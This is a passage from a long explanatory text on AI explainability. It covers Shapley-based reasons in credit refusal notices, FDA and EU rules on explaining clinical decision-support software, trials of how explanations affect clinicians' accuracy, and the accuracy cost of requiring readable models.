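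*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to avoid this problem. Nair, Feng and colleagues worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the procedure. The procedure compares the applicant with a reference, meaning a set of values that would earn approval, and calculates each factor's Shapley value. This is the factor's share of the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score, averaged over every order in which the factors could change.

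Suppose System A also approves people with at least 600 points. An applicant who uses 90% of her credit limit and has one year of credit history scores 560. The table compares her with two possible references.

| | First reference | Second reference |
|---|---|---|
| Use of limit and length of history | 10%, 10 years | 60%, 15 years |
| Reference's score | 720 | 700 |
| Score after switching only to her usage | 640 | 670 |
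| Score after switching only to her history | 690 | 600 |
| Score after switching to both (the applicant) | 560 | 560 |
| Share of the gap due to usage | 105 | 35 |
| Share of the gap due to history | 55 | 105 |

With the first reference, the lender has 160 points to explain. If it switches usage first, the score drops from 720 to 640, a loss of 80. If it switches history first, the score drops to 690, and switching usage then lowers it to 560, a loss of 130. Usage's share is the average of 80 and 130, which is 105. Switching history lowers the score by 30 points when done first and by 80 when done second, so history's share is 55, and the two shares add up to 160.

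For any number of factors n, the points lost to factor k are:

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ s(S) − s(S with k added) ]

The sum runs over every set S of factors that leaves out k, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The term s(S) is the model's score for a record with the applicant's values for the factors in S and the reference's values for the rest. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the factors in S change before k. With two factors, this fraction is always one half, so the result for usage is ½ × (720 − 640) + ½ × (690 − 560) = 105.

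The lender needs a score for every possible mixture of the two records, which means 4 scores for two factors, 1,024 for ten and about a million for twenty. Nair and colleagues consider twenty factors still manageable.

The calculation uses scores from System A itself, whereas methods such as LIME fit a simple linear model around the applicant and take the reasons from that model. Nair and colleagues warn that such an approximation fails when the refused applicant and the reference are far apart. The CFPB's concern about approximations therefore applies less to an exact Shapley calculation, though the lender may still have chosen a poor reference or a poor rule for sharing out the points.

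Overlapping factors cause a further difficulty. Nair and colleagues tried their method on 50,000 simulated credit card customers, using a neural network with ten factors. For one refused applicant, the four largest shares were accounts 30 days late (31%), the total amount overdue (29%), the age of her credit history (27%) and a second count of late accounts (17%). A notice listing those four would have given late payment three times. When the researchers treated the overlapping measures as one factor, late payment accounted for 76% of the gap and the age of her history for 30%. (The shares can exceed 100% because another factor counted in her favour.)

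Grouping also avoids some impossible records. If the calculation switches the amount overdue without switching the number of late accounts, the model scores a person who owes overdue money but has no late accounts. The training data included no one like that, so the score may be unreliable.

### How the reference changes the reason

With the second reference in the table, usage accounts for 35 points and history for 105. The same model still refuses the same applicant, but the leading reason has changed from something she could address fairly soon to something she mostly has to wait for. The notice would also obscure an easier route, because if she reduced her usage to 60% and changed nothing else, she would score exactly 600 and get the loan.

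The October 2026 study *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* measured how often this happens in simulated credit files. The researchers compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen first at random and then by how similar the model's trees treated them as being to the applicant. The leading reason changed for 32% of refused applicants. If the same proportion held for the lender's 1,500 refusals, 480 letters would open with a different reason, with no change in any decision.

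The choice of reference affected the reasons more than the model's errors did. The researchers knew every applicant's true risk because the data were simulated, so they could calculate the reasons a perfect model would produce. With the same references, the fitted and perfect models produced the same leading reason for 93% of refused applicants.

One applicant in the study had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of her credit limit. The randomly chosen references also used 53% on average, but only about half had any late payments, so her late payments were the leading reason. The most similar references had all paid late at some point but used only 27% of their limits, so her credit use became the leading reason. The researchers picked this case because the shift was unusually large, but matching applicants on one problem makes their other problems stand out in other cases too.

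Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a reference close to the cut-off. A notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused an applicant it might have approved, and to help her see where she fell short. A nearly perfect borrower is a poor benchmark for either purpose. Nair and colleagues' method allows a reference near the cut-off, but their illustration used a much safer one, with a predicted default risk of 1.6% when the limit for approval was 25%. The argument for a close reference is persuasive, but it narrows the choice without settling it, because both groups in the simulation had only just passed.

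### Testing whether the reasons are right

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a 2023 paper by the non-profit research centre FinRegLab and the Stanford economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, tested commercial and open-source explanation tools. It examined whether the factors a tool picked out drove a credit model's predictions, and whether different tools agreed. Some tools reliably identified important factors, even in complex models, but quality varied and no tool was best at every task. A lender therefore can't assume that a product will give accurate reasons for the lender's model, and the check that the CFPB called for in 2022 remains sensible after the withdrawal.

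Such a check needs a standard, and Shanklin and colleagues show that the available standards can conflict. One standard, sufficiency, tests whether the named factors alone can produce the model's output, and another, comprehensiveness, tests whether removing those factors changes the output.

A model might refuse anyone with a recent bankruptcy or a recent default, and an applicant might have both. A notice that names only the bankruptcy does well on sufficiency, because the bankruptcy alone would have led to refusal, but badly on comprehensiveness, because the model would still refuse her without the bankruptcy. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that calling an explanation "faithful" does not specify exactly what it implies about the model, and that the choice of test should depend on what the explanation is for.

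They apply this to the Shapley method with an example measured in log-odds, a scale on which credit models often add up risk. A short history and high credit use together add 4 to an applicant's risk, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 equally, giving history and credit use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit use figure alone would remove the whole 4, more than correcting either named factor would. If the bureau had recorded that figure wrongly, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

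An alternative rule, ranking each factor by what changing it alone would achieve, fails in the bankruptcy example. Changing either factor alone achieves nothing there, so neither would count as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues offer no rule that handles both cases. A lender can reduce the problem by naming more reasons. Regulation B would allow four, enough for the notice in their example to include everything that mattered, but that won't help much when a model has dozens of interacting factors.

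### Why lenders constrain their models

A correct calculation can still produce a confusing reason. In the simulated case above, the applicant with the overdue account had a credit history of more than 24 years. When she was compared with the randomly chosen references, the length of that history was the second-largest factor against her. This result was faithful to the model, because the researchers had built in a pattern in which, among people who use much of their credit, those with short histories are less risky.

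A lender could legally list "length of credit history" in her notice, since the law requires the actual reason even when its connection to risk is unclear. But she would probably conclude that the lender had made a mistake, and she would have no practical way to shorten her history to improve her credit.

Lenders can prevent such results by making a model monotone in certain factors, which means the predicted risk can move in only one direction as each factor changes. An extra missed payment, for example, can then never improve a score. If the applicant is worse than the reference on a monotone factor, switching from the reference value to hers never raises the score, whichever other factors have already been switched. The factor's Shapley value is an average of these changes in score, so it can't count in her favour. Likewise, a monotone factor on which she is better than the reference can't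 appear as a reason for refusing her.

Nair and colleagues argue that all credit models should meet this requirement wherever experts expect risk to move in one direction. They imposed it on six of their ten factors, and in their simulated data the constrained network ranked new customers slightly better than the unconstrained one.

They also want predicted risk to change smoothly. A decision tree sorts applicants into groups, so two people with almost identical finances can get quite different scores, which is hard to justify to the one who is refused. These jumps are usually small in an ensemble of many trees. A conventional scorecard has them too, because it gives fixed points to bands such as "one to two years of history". Even a readable model can therefore give reasons that an applicant wouldn't find sensible.

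Monotone constraints do not solve the problem of the reference. Every score in the System A example is consistent with a monotone model, in which the score falls as usage rises or history shortens, but the leading reason still depended on the reference used for comparison.

The constraints can also change decisions. If applicants with short credit histories and heavy credit use really were safer, as in the simulation, a model forced to always treat a longer history as better could not learn the pattern and would misjudge some applicants. If the pattern were only noise in the data, the constraint would remove a mistake. A lender that constrains System A keeps its thousand trees but may refuse different people, partly so that the reasons in its letters make sense.

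## What medical device regulators ask for, and whether it helps clinicians

US law arguably bars lenders from using a model to refuse applicants if they cannot work out why it refuses them. US medical device law is less strict about opaque software. If a company's software shows clinicians the basis of its recommendations, the company may be able to sell it without any review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the software doesn't, the company can still sell it as a medical device, but for most such products the company must first give the FDA evidence that they are safe and effective. The exemption makes sense if clinicians who can see the basis of a recommendation notice when the recommendation is wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption, with mostly discouraging results.

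### When decision-support software counts as a device

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's guidance on decision-support software lists four criteria, and exempt software must meet all of them:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a treatment guideline.
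3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

A program that looks for tumours on X-rays is therefore a device no matter how well it explains its results, and so is a program that advises patients directly. The fourth criterion matters most for software that uses a patient's medical record to make suggestions to a doctor, such as a list of drugs.

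The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. It still regards software that gives one specific recommendation as failing the third criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. One of the FDA's examples is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. Because such a tool no longer needs to show several options, the main safeguard is the doctor's ability to check its recommendation.

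The exemption doesn't cover urgent decisions. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease can benefit from the new policy, but one that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours can't. At a public briefing in March, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official explained that the doctor would not have time to consider the basis of the shorter-term prediction, though he added that not every 24-hour prediction fails for this reason. The agency is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which it believes gets worse under time pressure. Its guidance cites one conference paper from 2004 to support that belief.

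### What the software has to show

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state who should use it, for which patients, and with what data. It should describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the data they relied on and the results of clinical studies, so that doctors can judge whether it suits their patients. It should also give relevant facts about the individual patient and point out missing or unexpected data. These recommendations apply even if the software is complex or proprietary. Developers may use another approach if it allows independent review.

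Much of this explains the system in general, but that is not enough. In one example, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's written findings. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and published a summary of its performance. It fails the fourth criterion because doctors can't see which information it takes from the record, can't tell whether the training and test cases were independent or resembled their own patients, and aren't told the key variables behind a recommendation.

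Another program ranks treatments for depression by searching a database of clinical studies. It fails because it does not provide the full studies or identify those that best match the patient. A similar program that ranks cancer drugs passes because it does both.

None of this requires a readable model. Officials at the March briefing said that software built on a large language model could qualify if it sufficiently enabled independent review. The guidance also sets no test for whether the key variables shown on the screen produced the recommendation. A developer could presumably use an after-the-fact explanation, which might misidentify the reasons, as can happen in credit decisions.

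The 2026 revision adds that the information should be usable and should begin with what matters most to the decision, to avoid overloading the doctor. Some developers may need to test this with users. The FDA said it had no specific recommendations when asked what kind of test would be appropriate, but it may ask for such evidence if it doubts that a product qualifies.

### Clearing a device on its performance

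Software that fails any of the criteria can still reach the market. Its maker usually has to show that it is safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Depending on the product, the evidence may come from running the software on stored cases or from a study of clinicians using it, and neither requires anyone to know why the model gives a particular answer.

In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices published in January 2025, the FDA acknowledges that many models are opaque and rely on correlations that may not match any plausible biological mechanism. It therefore asks makers to state that a device uses AI, describe its inputs and outputs, and explain how its output fits into clinical work and how much the device automates compared with current practice. The draft defines transparency as making important information accessible and "functionally comprehensible".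 The guidance is still not final, but finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

In 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, jointly issued a set of principles called *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The regulators ask makers to consider who needs information about a device, why, what they need to know, and when and how to provide it. The information includes the device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. A maker that can't supply the logic can still follow the principles if it communicates what it does know.

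Medicine has long accepted treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands, and the philosopher Alex John London has defended judging medical AI the same way. The exemption for decision-support software instead gives priority to explanation. The developer of an opaque program has to prove its performance to the regulator, but a program whose recommendations are explained well enough may reach hospitals without the regulator ever examining its error rate.

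### European duties from August 2028

In the EU, an AI-enabled medical device is a high-risk system under the AI Act if device law requires an outside body to assess it. The law firm Reed Smith points out that the July 2026 amendments removed only AI in machinery from this part of the regime. Medical devices must therefore still comply from 2 August 2028. Their makers will then have to give hospitals the instructions and transparency that Article 13 requires. Under Article 14, they will also have to design the devices for human oversight, which includes helping users stay aware of automation bias.

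The European Commission may narrow some of these duties before they apply. The European Parliament and Council gave it the power to limit specific requirements for a product if existing EU law on that product protects people equally well. Device law already requires clinical evidence and instructions for use, so device makers could argue that parts of the AI Act duplicate it.

Patients have weaker rights to an explanation than borrowers do. Annex III does not list medical devices as a category, so a patient whose doctor relied on a diagnostic device has no right to an explanation under Article 86 unless the device also has a listed use, such as triage of emergency patients.

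### When adding an explanation changes the device

Suppose a company sells an FDA-cleared program that flags patients for a heart scan, and hospitals ask the company to add reasons for each flag. The company could add a list of factors calculated after each decision without changing which patients are flagged, but switching to an interpretable model, or to a language model that writes out its reasoning before deciding, might lead to different patients being flagged.

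US quality rules require a manufacturer to verify or validate every design change before introducing it. Since February 2026, they have done this by adopting the international standard ISO 13485. A cleared device also needs a new submission if the change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Replacing the model clearly could. Adding a list of factors might too if it led doctors to ignore more of the correct flags, even if the flags themselves didn't change. So the manufacturer can't rely only on the software's output being unchanged.

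A company can avoid repeated submissions by agreeing on changes with the FDA in advance. It describes the planned changes and how it will test them in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the agency's final guidance on these plans. If the plan covers the new explanation and the revised program passes the agreed tests, the company can release it without another submission. A plan that covers only retraining on new data would probably not extend to a program that now writes reasons before it decides. The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that keep learning after sale, which do not need another assessment for changes the maker specified at the first one.

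As with the lender's two systems, an old and a new program that are each wrong for 10% of patients could give different results for as many as 20%. A plan that requires only equal accuracy would allow all those changes. Running both versions on the same patients would reveal them, and doctors could then examine the cases in which the new version withholds a scan.

For generative AI, the FDA has so far published only questions and possible approaches. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that, under the agency's August 2026 discussion paper, the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device and not just the underlying model. The consultancy Innolitics quotes the paper as specifying the device "as configured and intended to be deployed" (*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). An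 instruction to give reasons first is part of the configuration, so under this approach the company would have to test the program with that instruction in place. The paper also suggests rerunning a modified device's original benchmarks. The FDA's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, stresses that the paper is neither draft guidance nor a proposed change of policy.

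UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, avoids the problem through its design. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. With this design, a company can reword the conversation without changing the decision rule, although it would still have to check how people respond to the new wording.

### Whether explanations make clinicians more accurate

A device's test results usually give the accuracy of the software alone, but patients are affected by the accuracy of the clinician who uses it. The two are related as follows:

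accuracy with software = p × r + (1 − p) × w

Here p is the share of cases the software gets right, r is how often clinicians are right in those cases, and w is how often they are right when the software is wrong. An after-the-fact explanation doesn't change p. It can raise r by leading clinicians to accept good advice, or w by helping them reject bad advice. The FDA's exemption depends heavily on w, because the agency has not checked p.

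Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested both effects in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in JAMA. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and gave them written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible, first on their own and then with a model's predictions. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to also see explanations, which were heat maps colouring the parts of a chest X-ray that most influenced the model.

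In some cases the researchers used software that was deliberately biased, for example by giving a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without software, and the table shows how many percentage points it rose or fell with it.

| Software | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

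Heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased software, and even this may have been chance (95% confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2). The maps often highlighted parts of the image that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, which could have alerted an attentive reader that something was wrong. The trial tested one kind of explanation in an online survey, and clinicians might take more care with real patients. But it is direct evidence against assuming that clinicians are protected from bad advice when they can see what it is based on.

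The form of an explanation can matter a good deal when the AI's advice is right. In *Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024), 220 physicians read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. Some saw the relevant area highlighted, and others saw similar images from earlier cases. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with highlighting and 85.3% with similar images. When it was wrong, they were right only 23.6% of the time with highlighting and 26.1% with similar images.

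If the software were right in 90% of cases, the formula would give an accuracy of 85.9% for physicians who saw highlighting (0.9 × 92.8 + 0.1 × 23.6) and 79.4% for the others. Both groups would be less accurate than the software alone. Highlighting does better overall because it makes physicians more likely to accept correct advice, not because it helps them catch errors. On these figures, it would do better unless the software were wrong more than three quarters of the time. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either form was better than none.

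The more encouraging evidence comes from dermatology. Chanda and colleagues built a system that explains its melanoma diagnoses in terms dermatologists use, such as irregular pigment, and marks where it finds each feature. In their first study (2024), with 116 dermatologists, the explanations increased confidence and trust but did not significantly improve accuracy over the AI's advice alone. In their second, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, and the explanations raised balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for melanomas and harmless moles) by 2.8 percentage points over advice alone. Explanations in a specialist's vocabulary may well be easier to check than a heat map, but an experiment with 16 images can't show how large the benefit would be in a clinic.

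Clinicians' opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its effect on their decisions. Nagendran and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of two drugs. AI suggestions influenced the doses they chose, but adding an explanation did not increase that influence. Doctors' reports of how useful they found the explanations did not predict whether the explanations had affected their prescribing. A company that tests its software under the fourth criterion by asking users whether they found the explanation helpful would therefore learn little about whether those users can catch the software's mistakes.

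*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, not limited to medicine. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. The combination tended to be more accurate than either alone when the person was better than the AI, but less accurate than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is a problem for the FDA's fourth criterion, under which doctors are meant to rely primarily on their own judgement even when the AI is more accurate.

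### Objections to requiring explanations

Before most of these trials, some critics had argued that regulators should not require explanations of medical AI. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, objected particularly to after-the-fact explanations. A second, simpler model produces these explanations, so doctors may think they understand a decision when they don't. Two very similar patients can also receive different explanations. And if regulators accept only models that can be explained well enough, developers may have to give up accuracy. Babic and colleagues wanted the FDA to focus on safety and effectiveness, especially how a device performs when its intended users operate it.

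Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) made a more practical objection in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care*. A heat map shows which part of an image influenced a model's output, but not what the model responded to there. If the coloured area covers part of a lung, the doctor still has to guess whether the model responded to signs of pneumonia or to something irrelevant, and she will tend to assume it used the same signs she would have. They recommended thorough validation on varied groups of patients instead. They still thought explanations were useful for studying a model's general behaviour, for example when developers look for faults.

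DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined models that appeared to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and found, partly with explanation methods, that the models relied on features such as text markers at the edges of the images. The models did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Validation at another hospital would have exposed the drop, but the explanations helped show its cause, which a developer needs to know to fix it. This is a good reason to give explanations to developers and regulators, but a weaker reason to show a heat map to a doctor assessing one patient.

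Others defend explanations for reasons other than accuracy. Amann and colleagues (2020) argued that leaving them out of clinical decision support threatens core ethical values in medicine, including the patient's ability to make an informed choice. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, accepts much of the criticism of after-the-fact explanations but concludes instead that high-stakes decisions should use readable models. The objection about a second model then no longer applies, because the explanation is the calculation itself. A doctor could still misread it or give it too much weight.

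The trials support Babic and colleagues' view that regulators should test the clinician and the software together. This is hardest to arrange for exempt products, because a company that believes its software meets all four criteria need not submit anything to the FDA. No reviewer will then check whether doctors notice when the software's advice is wrong.

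## What it costs to use only models people can read

Rudin wants important decisions to use readable models partly because she expects them to be about as accurate as complex ones. In the running example, the lender makes 100 more errors in 10,000 decisions if it replaces System A, the tree ensemble, with System B, the scorecard. Real comparisons suggest that this is a reasonable figure for tabular data, such as loan applications, although the difference is much larger for a few datasets. It also tends to be larger for free text and images.

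### How a simpler model can be more accurate

A tree ensemble can copy any scorecard by giving each band of points its own small tree. The best possible ensemble is therefore at least as accurate as the best possible scorecard. But a lender picks a model that fits a limited number of past loans, so it never finds the best possible version of either.

Statisticians split the error of the model it picks into three parts:

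R(f̂) = R* + [R(f_C) − R*] + [R(f̂) − R(f_C)]

R is the error rate on new applicants, f̂ is the model the lender ends up with, and f_C is the best model in C, the class it chose from. R* is the lowest error rate that any rule could reach with the same information. The first bracket is the approximation error, the extra error from considering only models in C. The second is the estimation error, the extra error from having limited data. Enlarging C reduces the approximation error or leaves it the same, but it usually increases the estimation error, because a flexible model can also fit chance patterns in the past loans that won't recur.

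The price of using a readable model is the difference between two such sums:

R(B) − R(A) = (extra approximation error of B) − (estimation error that B avoids)

The table splits the errors of Systems A and B in this way, using invented figures, and adds a newer lender with far fewer past loans, whose estimation errors are four times as large. (The unavoidable 10% is the minimum for a rule that refuses 1,500 people, as both systems do.)

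| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable error | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Approximation error | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Estimation error, established lender | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| **Total, established lender** | **11.0%** | **12.0%** |
| Estimation error, newer lender | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| **Total, newer lender** | **13.4%** | **12.9%** |

With the scorecard, the established lender makes 100 more errors and the newer lender makes 50 fewer. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) treats the demand for a readable model as a constraint on learning and shows how it can lower or raise accuracy. By this analysis, the published experiments in which accuracy fell don't contradict those in which it rose.

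*Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) measured how error falls as the training data grow, using 18 datasets and six families of model. Most of the curves fitted this form well:

error = a × n^(−b) + c

Here n is the number of training cases, a and b describe how fast the error falls, and c is a floor that more data can't lower. This floor is the sum of the unavoidable error and the approximation error described earlier. When trained on all the available data, boosting was the best family half the time and random forests a third of the time. Both are tree ensembles, and boosting builds its trees in sequence so that each corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Complex models therefore usually do best once there is enough data, but these counts don't measure how large their advantage is.

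### Rudin's argument that a readable model usually exists

Rudin set out her position in a 2019 essay, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Part of it rests on the Rashomon set, which takes its name from a Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The set contains every model that is almost as accurate as the best one:

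Rashomon set = all models f with R(f) ≤ R(best model) + ε

The number ε is the loss of accuracy the user will tolerate. If System A is the best model available and ε is one percentage point, the set includes every model that is wrong about at most 12% of applicants, so System B just qualifies.

Rudin argues that real datasets rarely have a single best model. Loan records, for example, are noisy and their columns contain overlapping information, so many different calculations predict default about equally well. If the set of good models is large and varied, it probably includes one that a person can read.

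Her survey with co-authors, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), draws on experience as well as theory, and says one might find it "absolutely magical" that simple and accurate models exist for so many real datasets. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* gives two examples. In one, researchers built a loan default model that an average bank customer could understand, and it was just under 1% less accurate than a complex one. If that means percentage points, a lender with 10,000 applicants would make slightly fewer than 100 extra errors. The other example is COMPAS, a risk tool used in US courts, which was no more accurate than a simple model based on age and criminal history.

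Semenova, Rudin and Parr later proposed a practical check in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022). A lender can train several different kinds of model before looking for a readable one. If they all reach similar accuracy, the Rashomon set is probably large and the search is worthwhile.

This argument is about what is likely, and a large set of accurate models could still contain none that people can read. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) says that the trade-off arises when no interpretable model belongs to the set of accurate ones. Whether it arises therefore depends on what counts as accurate, and the mathematics does not determine the right value of ε. With ε at half a percentage point, System B would drop out of the set, and the lender would have to find a better scorecard or accept that using a readable model reduces accuracy.

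A readable model may also be hard to find even if it exists. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 methods for building readable models and found that those that search for the smallest possible model take significantly longer to train. The extra computing time is probably a minor burden for a lender building a single scorecard.

When several models are almost equally accurate, switching to a readable one loses little accuracy, but it can change many decisions because those models can refuse different applicants.

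### Clustering, where the price is known

No theorem shows how much worse credit models in general perform when they have to be readable. There is such a theorem for clustering, which means sorting cases into groups without being told any right answers. A lender might use clustering to divide its customers into a few types.

In k-medians clustering, an algorithm chooses k centres and assigns each customer to one of them. The distance between a customer and a centre is the sum of their differences on each feature, and the goal is to make the total distance between customers and their assigned centres small. The resulting groups can be hard to describe because each boundary may depend on every feature.

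*Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (2020) proposed using a small decision tree instead. Each split compares one feature with a threshold, and each of the k leaves is a group, such as "customers with under two years of history who use more than half their limit". The "price of explainability" is the worst-case ratio, across all possible datasets, of the best tree's total distance to that of the best unrestricted clustering.

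Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, proved that this price is never more than

1 + H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1)

The limit is 2 for two groups, about 3.1 for five, 3.8 for ten and 6.2 for a hundred.

The proof uses a simple procedure that starts with the centres of a good unrestricted clustering. It makes cuts at random, choosing uniformly among those that separate centres still in the same part of the tree, and stops when every centre has its own leaf.

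Suppose there are two centres. A customer differs from her own centre by 1 unit of income and from the other centre by 9 units of credit history, and matches both on everything else. A cut that separates the centres can fall anywhere along those 10 units. If it falls on the 9 units of history, she stays with her own centre at distance 1. If it falls on the 1 unit of income, she ends up with the other centre at distance 9. Her expected distance is

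0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8

Moving the other centre 99 units away makes the mistake far worse but also far less likely, so the expected distance rises only to 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 99 = 1.98. It stays below 2, the limit for two groups, however far away the other centre is.

With a third centre, also 99 units away but on another feature, the procedure needs two cuts, and either could separate the customer from her own centre. The first does so with probability 1/199, and if it doesn't, the second does so with probability 1/100. Her expected distance is about 2.47, just under the limit of 2.5. The first risk is about half the second because the first cut has twice as many distant units to fall on, and this is where the 1/2 in the formula comes from.

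A better procedure could easily keep this one customer with its centre. But when many customers are in different positions, every possible cut may separate some of them from their centres. Gupta and colleagues constructed data for which any tree gives a total distance from points to their centres at least about ln k times that of the best unrestricted clustering, where k is the number of groups. The upper limit on this ratio also grows like ln k, so the two limits nearly match when k is large.

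The error increases by a much larger factor for k-means, which squares the distances and so gives more weight to large mistakes. That factor grows at least in proportion to k and at most in proportion to k × ln ln k. The method of building the tree also matters. *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* showed that popular ways of growing decision trees can produce clusterings that are worse than the best by an arbitrarily large factor.

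These results apply to the worst possible data, and Gupta and colleagues remark that practical data often allow good explainable clusterings. The results also measure distance rather than accuracy, so a lender can't convert a factor of 2 into a number of wrong refusals. They do prove that for some data no readable rule can match the best unrestricted clustering.

### Comparisons on tables of data

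Researchers at the business school INSEAD and the University of Antwerp compared readable and complex models on 90 public datasets, each with two possible outcomes to predict. They counted a decision tree, rule set or logistic regression as readable only if it had at most seven elements, such as rules or coefficients. The complex models included random forests, neural networks and very large versions of the readable ones.

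The best complex model beat the best readable one on 69% of the study's 90 datasets, measured by a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. The readable model was only slightly behind on most of those datasets, but it was far behind on a few, and far ahead on a few of the others. An average over all 90 would therefore describe hardly any of the difficult cases. INSEAD Knowledge, the school's magazine, reports that a readable model could be used without losing accuracy for almost 70% of the datasets, which fits the study's result only if the magazine treats a small loss as no loss.

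The complex models had a larger advantage when a straight-line boundary separated the two outcomes poorly, and a smaller one when much of the data was irrelevant noise. That fits Rudin's argument, since noise leaves many models about equally good. A lender's scorecard would often be longer than the study's limit of seven elements, so the study may overstate how much accuracy lenders would lose. But it also left out boosted trees, which are often the most accurate of the complex models, and that could make it understate the loss.

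The researchers also trained readable models to reproduce the best complex model's predictions rather than predict the real outcomes. This improved the readable models slightly on average, mainly on datasets where the complex model had outperformed them. The complex model may have filtered out some of the noise in the outcomes. A lender could similarly train a scorecard to copy System A, then use the scorecard to make decisions. The reasons in the lender's refusal letters would be correct because the scorecard would have refused the applicants.

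Bell and colleagues studied two public policy tasks and found that the result depended on how they measured accuracy. One was to predict which Portuguese pupils would fail, using 1,044 records. The other was to predict which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, using about 21,600 sales, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect. The table shows the best result in each group of models. "Precision in the top quarter" is the share of correct predictions among the 25% of cases that the model ranked highest.

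| | Best complex model | Best readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils, accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Pupils, precision in the top quarter | 77% | 77% |
| Houses, accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Houses, precision in the top quarter | 85% | 78% |

The readable models were almost as accurate overall in both tasks. But overall accuracy is the wrong measure if the assessors have time to inspect only a quarter of the houses, or about 5,400. A gap of seven points means that, with the readable model, about 380 more of those visits would be to houses below the price threshold. A lender that refuses 15% of its applicants should likewise compare the models on the people near and above its cut-off for risk, since it will approve most of the others under either model.

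The complex models in these studies are no longer the only serious alternatives. Developers now offer networks trained in advance on large numbers of artificial tables, which can make predictions for a new table without the usual training. *OmniTabBench* (2026) ran one of these, TabPFN, on 1,815 real datasets, about 12 times as many as an earlier evaluation. According to the benchmark *TabArena* (2025), the second version of TabPFN accepts up to 10,000 training cases, and a similar network, TabICL, accepts up to 100,000. A small lender's records would fit within these limits. Such a network is even harder to read than a tree ensemble, and if it is also more accurate on the lender's data, the lender gives up more accuracy by using a scorecard.

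### Additive models

Some of the best results for readability come from generalised additive models, which are a more flexible kind of scorecard. An additive model calculates a score as

score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each x is a factor, such as income, and each f is a curve that the computer learns from the data. A person can plot the curve for income and read off how many points a given income adds. A conventional scorecard works the same way but uses steps instead of curves.

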